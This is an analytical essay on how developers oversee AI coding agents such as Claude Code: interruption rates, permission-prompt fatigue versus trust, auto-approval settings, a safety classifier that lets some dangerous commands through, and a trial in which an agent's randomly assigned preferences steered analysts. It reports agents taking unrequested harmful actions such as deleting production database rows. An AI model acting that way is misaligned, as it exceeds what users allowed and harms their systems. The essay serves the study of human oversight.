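Anthropic found that Claude asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, but in the SWE-chat logs Claude asked in only 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, while users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2%. Baumann and colleagues were surprised that their figure for Claude's questions was so much lower than Anthropic's. They appear to have counted uses of Claude Code's question tool, and Anthropic may also have counted questions that Claude asked in ordinary text at the end of a turn. If so, much of the difference comes from definitions. Still, the two counts differ on whether the agent or the user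 stops the work more often, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on the agent to ask.

More interruptions on hard tasks needn't mean more supervision. Claude Code users interrupt a larger share of turns on complex tasks, but public API data show people supervising a smaller share of actions on such tasks. At least 33% of tool calls on the most complex tasks had no human involvement, compared with at least 13% on the simplest.

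Experienced users can interrupt a larger share of turns yet stop the agent less often per action, because more complex turns contain more actions. Suppose a newcomer's turn contains five actions and an experienced user's contains twelve, the figures Anthropic found for novices and experts at the task itself. If newcomers interrupt 5% of turns, they stop the agent once per 100 actions. If experienced users interrupt 9%, they stop it 0.75 times per 100 actions. Experienced users would then interrupt almost twice as often per turn but a quarter less often per action.

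### Why users stop the agent

The rise in interruptions is better evidence of closer monitoring if most interruptions correct the agent's work than if most come from impatience. Anthropic had Claude group a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason.

| Reason for interrupting | Share | Is it oversight? |
|---|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% | Yes, in most cases |
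| The agent was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% | Only when it was doing too much |
| The user had received enough help to go on alone | 7% | No |
| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing or committing | 7% | Partly, since the user keeps control of that step |
| To change the requirements mid-task | 5% | No, the user changed their mind |
| Reasons not listed | 32% | Unknown |

An interruption counts as oversight here if the user stopped the agent because of something it was doing or was about to do. In a clear example from Baumann and colleagues, a developer asked for a change to a README file, the document that introduces a project, and the agent began running installation commands. The developer stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

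Even the top row isn't purely oversight, because a user who supplies missing context may be making up for a vague request instead of catching a mistake. About a third of interruptions are therefore probably oversight. The share could be as high as 81% if it included every interruption for a slow or hanging agent or for an unlisted reason, but that is very unlikely.

Some interruptions are closer to giving up than to monitoring. Baumann and colleagues read the 50 sessions with the lowest success ratings and found that one of the most common problems was that the user stopped the agent before it produced anything useful and the session ended there. Some of those users had probably noticed the agent going wrong, while others may just have run out of patience.

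Anthropic doesn't break down the reasons for interruptions by tenure, so it's unclear whether experienced users correct the agent or add context more often. If the mix of reasons is the same at every level of experience, these interruptions rise from 1.6 to 2.9 per 100 turns, which would be evidence that experienced users step in more. But they could also stay at 1.6 per 100 turns and make up only 18% of experienced users' interruptions. The extra stops might then come from people who had lost patience with a slow agent or changed their minds. Separate tables for new and experienced users would distinguish these cases.

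The categories also depend on Claude's guess about why the user stopped the agent. If the user then types a correction, the reason is clear, but if they type nothing more, Claude has to infer it from what happened before.

### Supervision without interruptions

Developers also supervise agents in ways that don't involve interrupting them. For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers who regularly used agents work on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, thinking aloud. The developers then drew diagrams of how they supervise an agent. The researchers compared these diagrams with Sheridan's older account of how people supervise automated systems such as aircraft autopilots, and identified seven stages of supervision.

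| Stage | What the developer does | Does it appear as an interruption? |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Sets the goal, limits and approach, often over several drafts | Only if the log counts a refused plan |
| Monitor | Follows the agent's reasoning, commands and changes as it works | Only if the developer stops the agent |
| Wait | Leaves the agent running and does something else | No |
| Review | Reads the changes, runs tests and tries the program | No |
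| Teach | Sends the agent corrections after reviewing its work | No, it counts as pushback |
| Manual fix | Corrects the code personally | No |
| Update assets | Adds lessons to instruction files and other resources for later tasks | No |

Most interruptions happen while developers are monitoring an agent, but many interventions at this stage don't interrupt it. Developers sometimes sent the agent extra prompts without stopping it. When they saw a fundamental problem, they stopped it and went back to planning.

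Park and colleagues then used the seven stages to sort developers' discussions on Reddit. In a random sample of 30 threads, they marked 1,114 passages about supervision. Only 73 were about monitoring, compared with 74 about waiting, 204 about planning and 366 about reviewing. People may discuss reviewing more because it is more troublesome, so these counts don't measure how developers spend their time. But they suggest that measuring interruptions captures a small part of what developers consider supervision. SWE-chat is consistent with this, since its users pushed back after the agent's turn about ten times as often as they interrupted it.

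Planning is the clearest example of control that interruption rates don't measure. In its later report on expertise, Anthropic used a classifier to attribute each decision to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. A user who makes the important decisions before the agent starts has less reason to stop it later.

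Better supervision can therefore lower the interruption rate. Developers in the Reddit threads described detailed plans that let an agent run for days without interruption and freed them to manage other agents. If experienced users plan more carefully, that planning has already prevented some interruptions, so their 9% rate understates their supervision. If they plan less carefully, they may be interrupting to fix problems that a better plan would have avoided. Anthropic's curves don't show which is true, so a rise or fall in the interruption rate isn't enough to tell whether supervision is improving.

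### Several agents, or none in view

Park and colleagues found that the developers they observed clearly distinguished monitoring an agent from waiting for it. Some used the wait to plan the next task or supervise another agent, and one said he might watch YouTube. Many switched between monitoring and waiting within a single turn. One would read the output for a while, do something else, then return and stop the agent if something looked badly wrong.

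Anthropic counts an interruption the same way whether the developer watched every step or came back after ten minutes away. But the developer who was away may find ten minutes of mistaken work to undo. The time between the agent's mistake and the developer's stop would measure monitoring better than the number of stops, although somebody would have to identify the mistake first.

Running several agents at once should, if anything, lower the share of turns a developer interrupts. A developer who interrupts 5% of turns when watching one agent continuously would interrupt about 1.7% when splitting the same attention evenly across three. To reach 9% with three agents, the developer would have to be about 5.4 times as likely to step in during each minute of watching.

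Cursor's heaviest users often start new agents while others are running, and heavy users of Claude Code may do the same. If so, longer watching is unlikely to explain the rise in the interruption rate to 9%, because each agent gets less attention. Part of the rise may come from developers returning to a waiting agent when there is already a reason to stop it. Experienced users may also notice problems faster when they look, which would support Anthropic's suggestion that they have better instincts. But Claude Code users may divide their attention less than Cursor's heaviest users do, in which case longer watching could still explain the rise. Separate interruption rates for sessions run alone and side by side would help, but Anthropic hasn't published them.

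Some developers hand the monitoring to software. Park and colleagues quote one who had other agents watch for an agent that got stuck, and another who built a relay between Claude and Codex that freezes and alerts him if anything odd happens. Others use hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at set points in the agent's work, to test the code after each edit and immediately tell the agent if it has broken something. A developer with such a setup might never interrupt a turn and still keep some control over the work. The researchers didn't measure how often these setups catch mistakes, so their study doesn't show how well the setups work.

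An agent left to run unattended may also be doing little that needs watching. Jellyfish Research looked at a small sample of the longest Claude Code runs in its records. One agent had run for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build to finish, and another checked on something every ten minutes and produced no output.

Other long turns produce a lot of code while the user is mostly away. In the group with the longest turns, those with little human involvement produced an average of about 11,800 net lines of code, compared with about 1,000 when the human was active more than half the time. The analysts caution that the type of task may explain part of this difference, since some tasks need less code and more human input. Even so, a developer who is away for most of such a turn can't stop the agent as it writes, and will first see much of the code when reviewing it.

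## Do people stop approving because of trust or because of fatigue?

Full auto-approval rises from about 20% of newcomers' sessions to over 40% of experienced users', which Anthropic interprets as a sign that trust builds with use. But a developer with several hundred sessions may also have answered thousands of permission prompts, and may have turned them off because they were tired of answering them.

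Repeated prompts can wear people down in two ways. Some developers get annoyed by the interruptions and change a setting to stop the prompts. Others leave the prompts on but no longer read them. This is habituation, a weaker response to something a person has seen many times. Only the developers who change the setting can raise the auto-approval rate. Habituation might even delay changing the setting, since answering a prompt takes less effort if you don't read it.

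### Habituation to security warnings

Researchers studied habituation in computer users long before coding agents existed. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) lists eleven earlier studies, all conducted in a single sitting. In one from 2013, users saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession, and only 14% noticed immediately when its text changed. In another, from 2012, 81% of participants ignored a warning about a download, and 56% of those who ignored it later blamed the warnings they saw every day.

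Vance and colleagues showed people security warnings on five consecutive workdays while tracking their eye movements and scanning their brains. Attention to the warnings fell over the week, despite partly recovering between days. In a second, three-week experiment, people installing apps on their phones heeded permission warnings much less by the end. The drop was smaller when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

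Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings* describes three experiments in which people who had got used to ordinary notifications also paid less attention to security warnings, and suggests that this can happen even when they can tell the two apart. Something similar may happen with a coding agent, because a prompt to delete a folder looks much like earlier prompts to run tests.

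### Users approve almost every prompt

Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in its August announcement of the new default that they approved 97%. Anthropic doesn't say whether it calculated both figures the same way, but if it did, refusals fell from 7% to 3%. Anthropic thinks an approval rate this high suggests many users are clicking "by reflex", though it acknowledges that most of the requests are probably routine.

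The approval rate alone can't show whether people read the prompts. If two in every 100 requests deserved a refusal, a developer who read every prompt and always judged correctly would approve 98% of them, and one who never read them would approve 100%. The observed 97% is closer to the careful developer's rate, but this is weak evidence of careful reading because some refusals have nothing to do with danger. The rise from 93% to 97% could also come from better models that make fewer bad requests.

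Anthropic's second piece of evidence is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they evidently don't approve everything they are shown. But plans differ from permission prompts in purpose as well as frequency. Developers often use plan mode to discuss the approach, so rejecting a plan can be a way of asking for a better draft.

Plans also give people more to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval screens across products and finds that plans and previews of file changes carry the most information, while the usual prompt for a command shows only the command, on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes how a request to run a setup script can look routine but allow whatever code the script contains. A developer may therefore approve a harmful command even after reading it carefully,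 without being habituated to prompts.

### How users loosened their settings

By June 2026, many users had themselves reduced the number of approval prompts, and 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands by hand. About 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% had a rule covering an entire programming language, such as Python, which Anthropic considers almost equivalent to allowing every command. If these are percentages of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. If they are percentages of the rule-writers, about a quarter of active users had a very broad rule.

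A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. The 62% includes people who still approve most commands by hand, because one click in one session is enough to be counted.

Anthropic reports that the share of users with an allow-rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. An allow-rule stays in the settings file until somebody deletes it, so this share tends to grow as accounts get older, even if people write new rules no faster. The growth therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people were getting more tired or more trusting.

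Fatigue explains the broad approval rules slightly better than trust does. A developer who had learned that the agent handles tests well could approve only the test command, whereas a rule for all Python commands also covers scripts nobody has seen. But a Python project may involve dozens of slightly different commands, and someone who trusts the agent with all of them would find it tedious to list each one.

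### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Approval rates can't show whether people refuse requests they clearly should refuse. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, described earlier, tested this by showing each tester one dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation was about the permission prompts.

The testers refused the command in 13.6% of cases. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier, which blocked 89%. The table combines the two results. Anthropic published the totals and the two cells where the testers and the classifier disagreed, and the other cells follow by subtraction.

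| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands the classifier missed, so requiring both to approve a command would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison pointed out that auto mode still lets through 11% of the dangerous commands.

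The most direct evidence on fatigue is that testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. Habituation would produce this pattern, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. If the swap came after a fixed time, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts would have been the fastest clickers, who may have been careless from the start. The decline would then partly reflect who reached 50 prompts, much as the tenure curves may partly reflect who reached 750 sessions.

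Testers caught only 17% of dangerous commands even before they had much time to tire, so fatigue from the session does not explain most of the failures. Some testers may already have been habituated by months of using coding agents at work. Others may not have understood the command, or may have approved it because, as noted earlier, they had little to lose.

That last explanation is plausible because developers say they behave this way. In the survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 82.2% of the software practitioners who answered the questions on permissions said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment. A tester who approved deleting files in a disposable project may have made a sensible decision that they would not make on their employer's server.

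Anthropic had a new default to justify, and it also chose clearly dangerous commands, the kind its classifier is meant to block. In March, it had been more cautious, writing that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully.

The experiment also provides little evidence about what happens over months, because each tester saw one dangerous prompt in one session. Work by Vance and colleagues suggests that a loss of attention within a session can build up over days and weeks, despite some recovery in between. Their participants were reading security warnings on a computer or phone, though, so attention could decline at a quite different rate among developers using an agent.

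### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real work from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model scored the harm in each session from 0 (such as overwriting a scratch file) to 10 (such as leaking a company's entire source code), and separately scored how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action.

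Unrequested harm at level 7 or above, which corresponds to deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

The main problem is that these are percentages of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose serious unrequested harm occurred in 10 of every 100,000 sessions under both manual approval and auto mode, and the safety systems flagged all 10. If they also flagged enough harmless sessions to bring the totals to 159 for manual approval and 417 for auto mode, the percentages would be 6.3% and 2.4%, although the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report how often its systems flag manual-approval and auto-mode sessions.

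The users weren't comparable either. Auto mode was still optional, and Anthropic advised people to keep reviewing changes to high-stakes infrastructure themselves. If they followed that advice, the manual sessions contained more high-stakes work.

It is also unclear how often a person approved the harmful action. Many users in Manual mode have broad allow-rules, so a rule may have let the action through without a prompt. In that case the user wasn't clicking by reflex, although they may have written the rule because they were tired of the prompts. The comparison gives some reason to think that manual approval misses serious harm in practice, but it doesn't help to decide between trust and fatigue.

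### What developers say about their own habits

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions on permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee said they had worried about permissions at first, but the requests all started to look alike and "after that, I stopped caring".

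Trust was also common. In the same survey, 31.8% said they watched the agent less closely after it had worked reliably several times, and 57.0% were more likely to grant a request if they trusted the tool or its vendor. Respondents could choose several answers, so many may have felt both trust and fatigue. The survey doesn't show how many had turned off their prompts, or whether trust or fatigue led them to do it.

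Some developers stopped checking because they were in a hurry. One interviewee said that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster, and another almost gave up reviewing when a delivery was due in three hours. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of problems, 80 of which involved automatic approval. Some of those users had knowingly accepted the risk to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. A developer who doesn't trust the agent and still reads its prompts can therefore turn them off anyway.

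People probably overestimate how careful they are. Almost half of the respondents (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully, but only 13.6% of testers refused a dangerous command, a gap that seems too large for the artificial setting alone to explain. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review.

### The same reviewers over seven months

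The only evidence here that follows the same people for months comes from code review. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests written by coding agents, and compared the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews. Approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The average number of comments per review fell from 1.01 in the first tenth of a reviewer's history to 0.79 in the last tenth.

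From January to June 2025, approval of pull requests written by people in the same repositories fell from 37.8% to 29.1%, so these reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient with everyone. In Awan's study, by contrast, reviewing also became more permissive in repositories without agents. However, the human pull requests in the study by Yu and colleagues came from repositories where agents also submitted code, and reviewers may have come to expect less from human code because they were comparing it with the agents' work.

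Yu and colleagues favour habituation over trust as the explanation because approvals rose while comments fell. They argue that a reviewer who had learned to trust the agent would approve more but still inspect the code as closely. That seems wrong, because people who have good reason to trust a colleague's work usually check it less, and better code gives a reviewer less to comment on. Reviewers also tend to write comments when they ask for changes, so a fall in such requests would by itself reduce the number of comments. The researchers did not measure whether the agents' code improved, and they acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if it had.

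In the later half, the reviewers still withheld approval from more than 60% of the agents' pull requests, whereas Claude Code users refuse about 3% of permission prompts. Evidence about how people judge finished code may therefore not apply to how they respond to requests in the middle of a task.

### When would people switch?

Trust and fatigue both grow with the number of sessions, so the tenure curve can't separate their effects. But we would expect them to lead to different behavior just before a user turns off the prompts, and afterwards.

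| | If trust is the reason | If fatigue is the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | Many sessions in which the agent did good work | Many prompts, or one very long session, whatever the results |
| What the user stops approving | Commands and projects that have gone well | Whatever causes the most prompts |
| After a costly mistake | The prompts come back | The prompts stay off, or return only briefly |
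| When a new model arrives | Some users check more closely for a while | No change |

Two developers could each complete 30 sessions without trouble, one answering three prompts per session and the other 30 because her project involves more commands. If trust leads people to turn off the prompts, the two should be about equally likely to do so at this point. If fatigue leads them to, the developer who has answered 900 prompts should be much more likely to do so than the one who has answered 90.

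Anthropic could test this on accounts that still use prompts by estimating the chance h that a user switches to full auto-approve in the next session:

log(h / (1 − h)) = α + β × (prompts answered so far) + γ × (sessions without a serious mistake)

Here α sets the baseline, β measures the effect of prompts and γ measures the effect of good experiences. A positive β with γ near zero would point to fatigue, and a positive γ with β near zero would point to trust. The records don't show which sessions went well, so an analyst would have to infer it from signs such as refused prompts, pushback and abandoned work. Projects with many prompts may also differ in other ways, such as involving riskier commands.

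A sandbox offers another test because it removes prompts without asking the user to trust the agent more. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, Anthropic reported that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84%. If fatigue drives people to bypass mode, developers who use the sandbox should be much less likely to switch to that mode. No results have been published for either test.

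The evidence on timing is indirect. In the tester experiment, refusals fell to 5% after about 50 prompts, which many developers would reach within a day or two. Auto-approval, however, kept rising over hundreds of sessions. If people stop reading prompts in their first week, habituation can't explain why some wait until their 300th session to turn the prompts off. The continued rise would have to come from something slower, such as growing trust, mounting annoyance or more cautious users gradually leaving.

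Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions already ran about 20% of them on full auto-approve, when they had little experience with the agent to base their trust on. Some may have learned to trust other agents, and others probably disliked prompts from the start. Trust gained by using Claude Code can explain at most the increase above that 20%.

### What experienced users want instead

Developers who tire of constant prompts may still want to be consulted. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) reports a survey of 21 software engineers who used coding agents. Twenty had programmed for at least eight years, and 20 used agents at least weekly. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted it to do so only when something risky or unexpected came up. Their most common worries were subtle bugs that get through review (13 people) and losing their understanding of the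 code (12).

A prompt before each command helps little with either worry, because a subtle bug is in the code rather than in the command that runs it. A developer could reasonably turn off these prompts and still want to discuss the plan, which would fit the high rejection rate for plans. But the sample is very small, and the survey didn't cover whether these engineers had turned off their prompts, or why.

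Shukla and colleagues used the results to design Hedwig, a coding agent that learns from a developer's past decisions when to ask. They tested it only on synthetic records of developers' decisions. Hedwig infers that someone wants fewer check-ins once they have approved at least 90% of requests. That makes sense if approvals express trust, but Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or time pressure. The average Claude Code user approves 97% of permission prompts, and would pass Hedwig's threshold even without reading them.

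## Do experienced users trust the agent in the right places?

Developers who stop approving actions because they trust the agent may be wrong to trust it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Trust that exceeds the automation's abilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust.

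Trusting automation too much or too little causes problems. When an automated navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew didn't step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

Lee and See also separate trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. Turning on auto-approve is reliance, so the approval settings in a usage log don't show how much a user trusts the agent or whether that trust is deserved.

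Complacency is checking an automated system less than its reliability and the stakes warrant. It can occur even when trust is calibrated. A developer may correctly believe that the agent gets 99 tasks in 100 right, and still be complacent if they check nothing and the hundredth task deletes customer records. Psychologists also use the term automation bias. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Human Trust Calibration*, citing a 2010 paper by Parasuraman and Manzey, explains it as over-relying on automated decision aids even when they give incorrect information.

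Asking people how trusting they are is a poor way to find the complacent ones. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. This is only one experiment, but it suggests that developers who admit to watching the agent less closely aren't necessarily worse at catching its mistakes.

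### The same delegation, well or badly placed

A rise in auto-approval from 20% to 40% of sessions could be an improvement or a mistake, depending on which sessions people auto-approve. Suppose the agent goes wrong in 5% of routine sessions and 30% of sessions that change a database, and that 600 of a developer's 1,000 sessions are routine. A developer who auto-approves 400 routine sessions will have about 20 that go wrong without approval prompts. A developer who auto-approves 40% of each kind will have about 60. Both developers auto-approve 40% of their sessions, so they would appear at the same point on Anthropic's chart.

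Lee and See call trust functionally specific when a person trusts each part of a system according to how well that part works. Trust can also be specific in time, if it rises and falls with the system's abilities. A developer whose trust is specific in time would check the agent's work more closely after switching to an unfamiliar model.

Experience doesn't guarantee that users trust the agent in the right places. Lee and See cite a study in which pilots, who were used to automation, relied on it more than students did. In another, workers adapting to new technology based their trust first on trial and error, then on understanding how the technology worked, and finally on faith. A developer who has reached that last stage may delegate a lot without looking at the agent's recent results.

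### Telling good turns from bad ones

Interruptions allow a more direct test if someone knows which turns went wrong. In this invented example, Mia is new to the agent, while Omar and Petra are experienced. Each has 1,000 turns, of which 100 go wrong.

| User | Turns interrupted | Bad turns interrupted (of 100) | Good turns interrupted (of 900) | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 50 | 20 | 30 | 1.0 |
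| Omar | 90 | 60 | 30 | 2.1 |
| Petra | 90 | 30 | 60 | 1.0 |

Mia interrupts 5% of turns, and Omar and Petra each interrupt 9%, matching the rates in Anthropic's data. But only Omar has become better at telling bad turns from good ones, while Petra interrupts more of both.

The last column gives d-prime, a measure from signal detection theory of how well each person tells bad turns from good ones. Someone with a d-prime of 0 interrupts bad turns no more often than good ones. If they saw one good turn and one bad turn side by side, Mia and Petra would each pick out the bad one about 76% of the time, and Omar would do so about 93% of the time.

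The formula is

d′ = z(share of bad turns interrupted) − z(share of good turns interrupted)

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For Mia, this is z(0.20) − z(0.033) = −0.84 + 1.83 ≈ 1.0.

Petra catches ten more bad turns than Mia but also makes 30 more needless stops. If a needless stop takes a few seconds and a missed bad turn wastes an hour, her extra interruptions are worthwhile. More interruptions can therefore make work safer even if users' judgment hasn't improved.

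Omar would supervise better than Mia even if he interrupted less often. If he watched only half of his turns, he would interrupt about 45, of which 30 would be bad and 15 good. His interruption rate of 4.5% would be slightly lower than Mia's, but he would catch 50% more bad turns than she does.

If Mia took on harder tasks but judged turns as before, her interruption rate would rise and her d-prime would stay the same. This is because d-prime is calculated from two separate figures, the share of bad turns she interrupts and the share of good ones. If 200 of the 1,000 turns went wrong, she would interrupt 40 bad turns and about 27 good ones, a rate of 6.7%. For harder tasks alone to raise her rate to 9%, about a third of her turns would have to go wrong.

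The measure doesn't account for how serious an error is or how much damage the agent did before the user stopped it, and both matter to developers. For example, it counts a misnamed variable and a deleted database as one bad turn each.

The test is hard to apply to real users because usage logs don't label turns as good or bad. Pushback isn't an adequate substitute for labels, because users don't complain about mistakes they don't notice. Interrupted turns are also hard to judge, since the agent might have corrected itself if the user had let it continue.

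Researchers could get around both problems by planting errors in randomly chosen turns, in a safe environment, and comparing users who have had different numbers of sessions. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers came close, but it planted only one command per person. If the testers refused ordinary prompts at about the same rate as Claude Code users (3%), their 13.6% refusal rate for the dangerous command gives a d-prime of about 0.8.

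### Better results with fewer interventions

Anthropic's data on its own staff are the best evidence that people are delegating more for good reason. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. If the staff had been trusting the agent too much, we would expect results to get worse as they stepped in less.

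The two figures cover different sets of sessions, however. Anthropic had Claude sort sessions into four levels of complexity and judge whether each task succeeded. The success rate covers only the most complex level, while the intervention figure is an average over sessions in general. Claude was also judging work done by Claude, so some of the successes may have contained mistakes that it missed.

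Better models could explain both changes without any improvement in the staff's judgment. Anthropic's text doesn't give the success rates, but suppose, for example, that the rate doubled from 28% to 56%. Failures would then fall from 72% to 44% of sessions, a drop of 39%, matching the drop in interventions. If the agent needed correcting only in sessions that ended in failure, the staff could have stepped in as often per failure in December as in August.

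The fall in interventions per session may not conflict with the rise in interruptions per turn among Claude Code users, because interventions are probably a much broader category than interruptions. A user who interrupted 9% of turns would need 60 turns to reach 5.4 interruptions, and a typical Claude Code session has about four turns.

Suppose interventions include every follow-up message and every interruption. In August, a typical staff session might have had six turns, with five follow-up messages and interruptions in 5% of turns, or 5.3 interventions. In December, it might have had four turns, with three follow-ups and interruptions in 9% of turns, or about 3.4 interventions. These invented sessions nearly match the published averages. The total fell even though the interruption rate per turn almost doubled, because the agent needed fewer instructions and sessions got shorter as a result.

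Anthropic also surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 people in detail, according to Briefly's *Anthropic studied its own engineers to see how AI is changing work*. Staff felt more productive and able to take on a wider range of technical work. But people can feel productive while missing the agent's mistakes, so this isn't evidence that staff trust the agent in the right places.

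Anthropic calls the gap between what its models can handle and what users let them do a "deployment overhang", which in Lee and See's terms amounts to distrust. As an illustration, it cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours, whereas only one Claude Code turn in 1,000 lasts longer than about 42 minutes.

As Anthropic points out, the two numbers measure different things. METR's figure is how long the task would take a human, and the agent may finish it much faster. A 50% success rate also means the agent fails half the time, so a user with calibrated trust would check its work on such tasks. The comparison therefore gives little reason to think Claude Code users should supervise less.

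### Analysts who followed a coin flip

*How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (Anthropic, 27 October 2026) describes a later experiment that gives more reason for doubt. In this randomised trial, 50 professional analysts used Claude Code for a statistical analysis to decide whether a fictional farming cooperative should extend an advisory programme to all its members or end it.

The analysis required four decisions before the final recommendation. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options:

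- Measure farms' output per hectare or per unit of operating cost.
- Compare farms by adjusting for their differences in level, or by difference-in-differences.
- Assess all members or only the farms enrolled in the programme.
- Give each farm equal weight or weight farms by production.

Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes an experiment in which every decision had two defensible options. For each participant and decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the participants didn't know this. The agent had to make an honest case for its side without misrepresenting the data, and to give up its position if the evidence went against it.

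Across the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's favoured option 86% of the time. The agent did not determine all of those choices, because someone who ignored it would still match it half the time by chance. If the analysts adopted the agent's view in 72% of decisions and made up their own minds in the other 28%, they would match it by chance in half of those, or 14% of all decisions, which brings the total to the observed 86%. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin's paper on the trial, also estimates the agent's effect at 72 percentage points.

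The agent strongly influenced every decision, with agreement ranging from 81% on which farms to assess to 92% on how to measure output, according to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*. Having an opinion beforehand helped only partly. Analysts who had already taken a side switched in 60% of cases when the agent argued for the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them.

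The effect on the final recommendation was weaker. When the agent favoured extending the programme, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it favoured ending it. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that this effect was statistically significant in the unadjusted analysis (p = 0.037) but not in the main analysis, which adjusted for participants' characteristics (p = 0.069). By then the analysts had their own numerical results to draw on.

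But the agent had already influenced those results. In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues used only the agent's randomly assigned preferences to predict recommendations to extend or end the programme, and were right 82% of the time. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. A developer could be influenced in the same way by accepting the agent's suggested database design and then making sensible choices that follow from it.

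The analysts often didn't mention this influence. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, and more than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. People who don't notice an agent's influence will find it hard to learn when to resist it.

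This also matters for interpreting usage records. Anthropic's report on expertise attributes about 70% of planning decisions to users. In the trial, the analysts made the choices, and someone reading a log might well credit them with every one, even though a coin flip determined most of the answers.

### What the trial leaves open

The trial measured deference, which isn't the same as misplaced trust. Both options were defensible, so an analyst who accepted the agent's suggestion didn't make a mistake. Someone with no strong preference may reasonably accept a well-argued suggestion to save time. To show overtrust, the trial would have needed to include decisions on which the agent was wrong, and testing calibration would also have required some on which it was right.

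Anthropic had also made the agent's preferences stronger than they might be in ordinary use. UA.News' *Analysts chose the AI’s position in 86% of cases* reports that Anthropic lists the single task as a limitation. The analysts may have been less motivated to defend their views for a fictional cooperative than they would be with a client's money at stake. The effect in everyday work could therefore be considerably smaller.

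Eleven more analysts chose to work without the agent. Six of them made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50 who used it. Their median time was 90 minutes, against 65 for those who used the agent. These differences can't be attributed to the agent, because the eleven had less experience on average and had chosen not to use it. The agent may still have prevented errors, which would be a good reason to trust it.

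The trial's main results also don't show whether experience with coding agents reduced deference. The four effects the researchers registered concern the agent's preference, and the 86% pools all 50 analysts. That average does limit how much experienced users could have differed from the rest. If half of the analysts were experienced and the other half always followed the agent, the experienced half must have agreed with it in 72% of decisions. But if fewer than about three in ten were experienced, they could have ignored the agent altogether.

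Turner suggests instructing the agent to state such choices and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently. A developer could put this in their standing instructions for Claude Code. Doing so would be a sign of well-placed trust, but it wouldn't show up in the auto-approve rate or the interruption rate.

### Does experience help people catch errors?

Expertise in the work doesn't reliably protect people from following a tool too readily. The Transmitter describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used the tool. The same article reports that a manipulated listing price swayed experienced estate agents as much as students, though the agents largely denied it. Neither study closely matches developers' use of coding agents, because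 both concern professional skill rather than practice with a particular tool.

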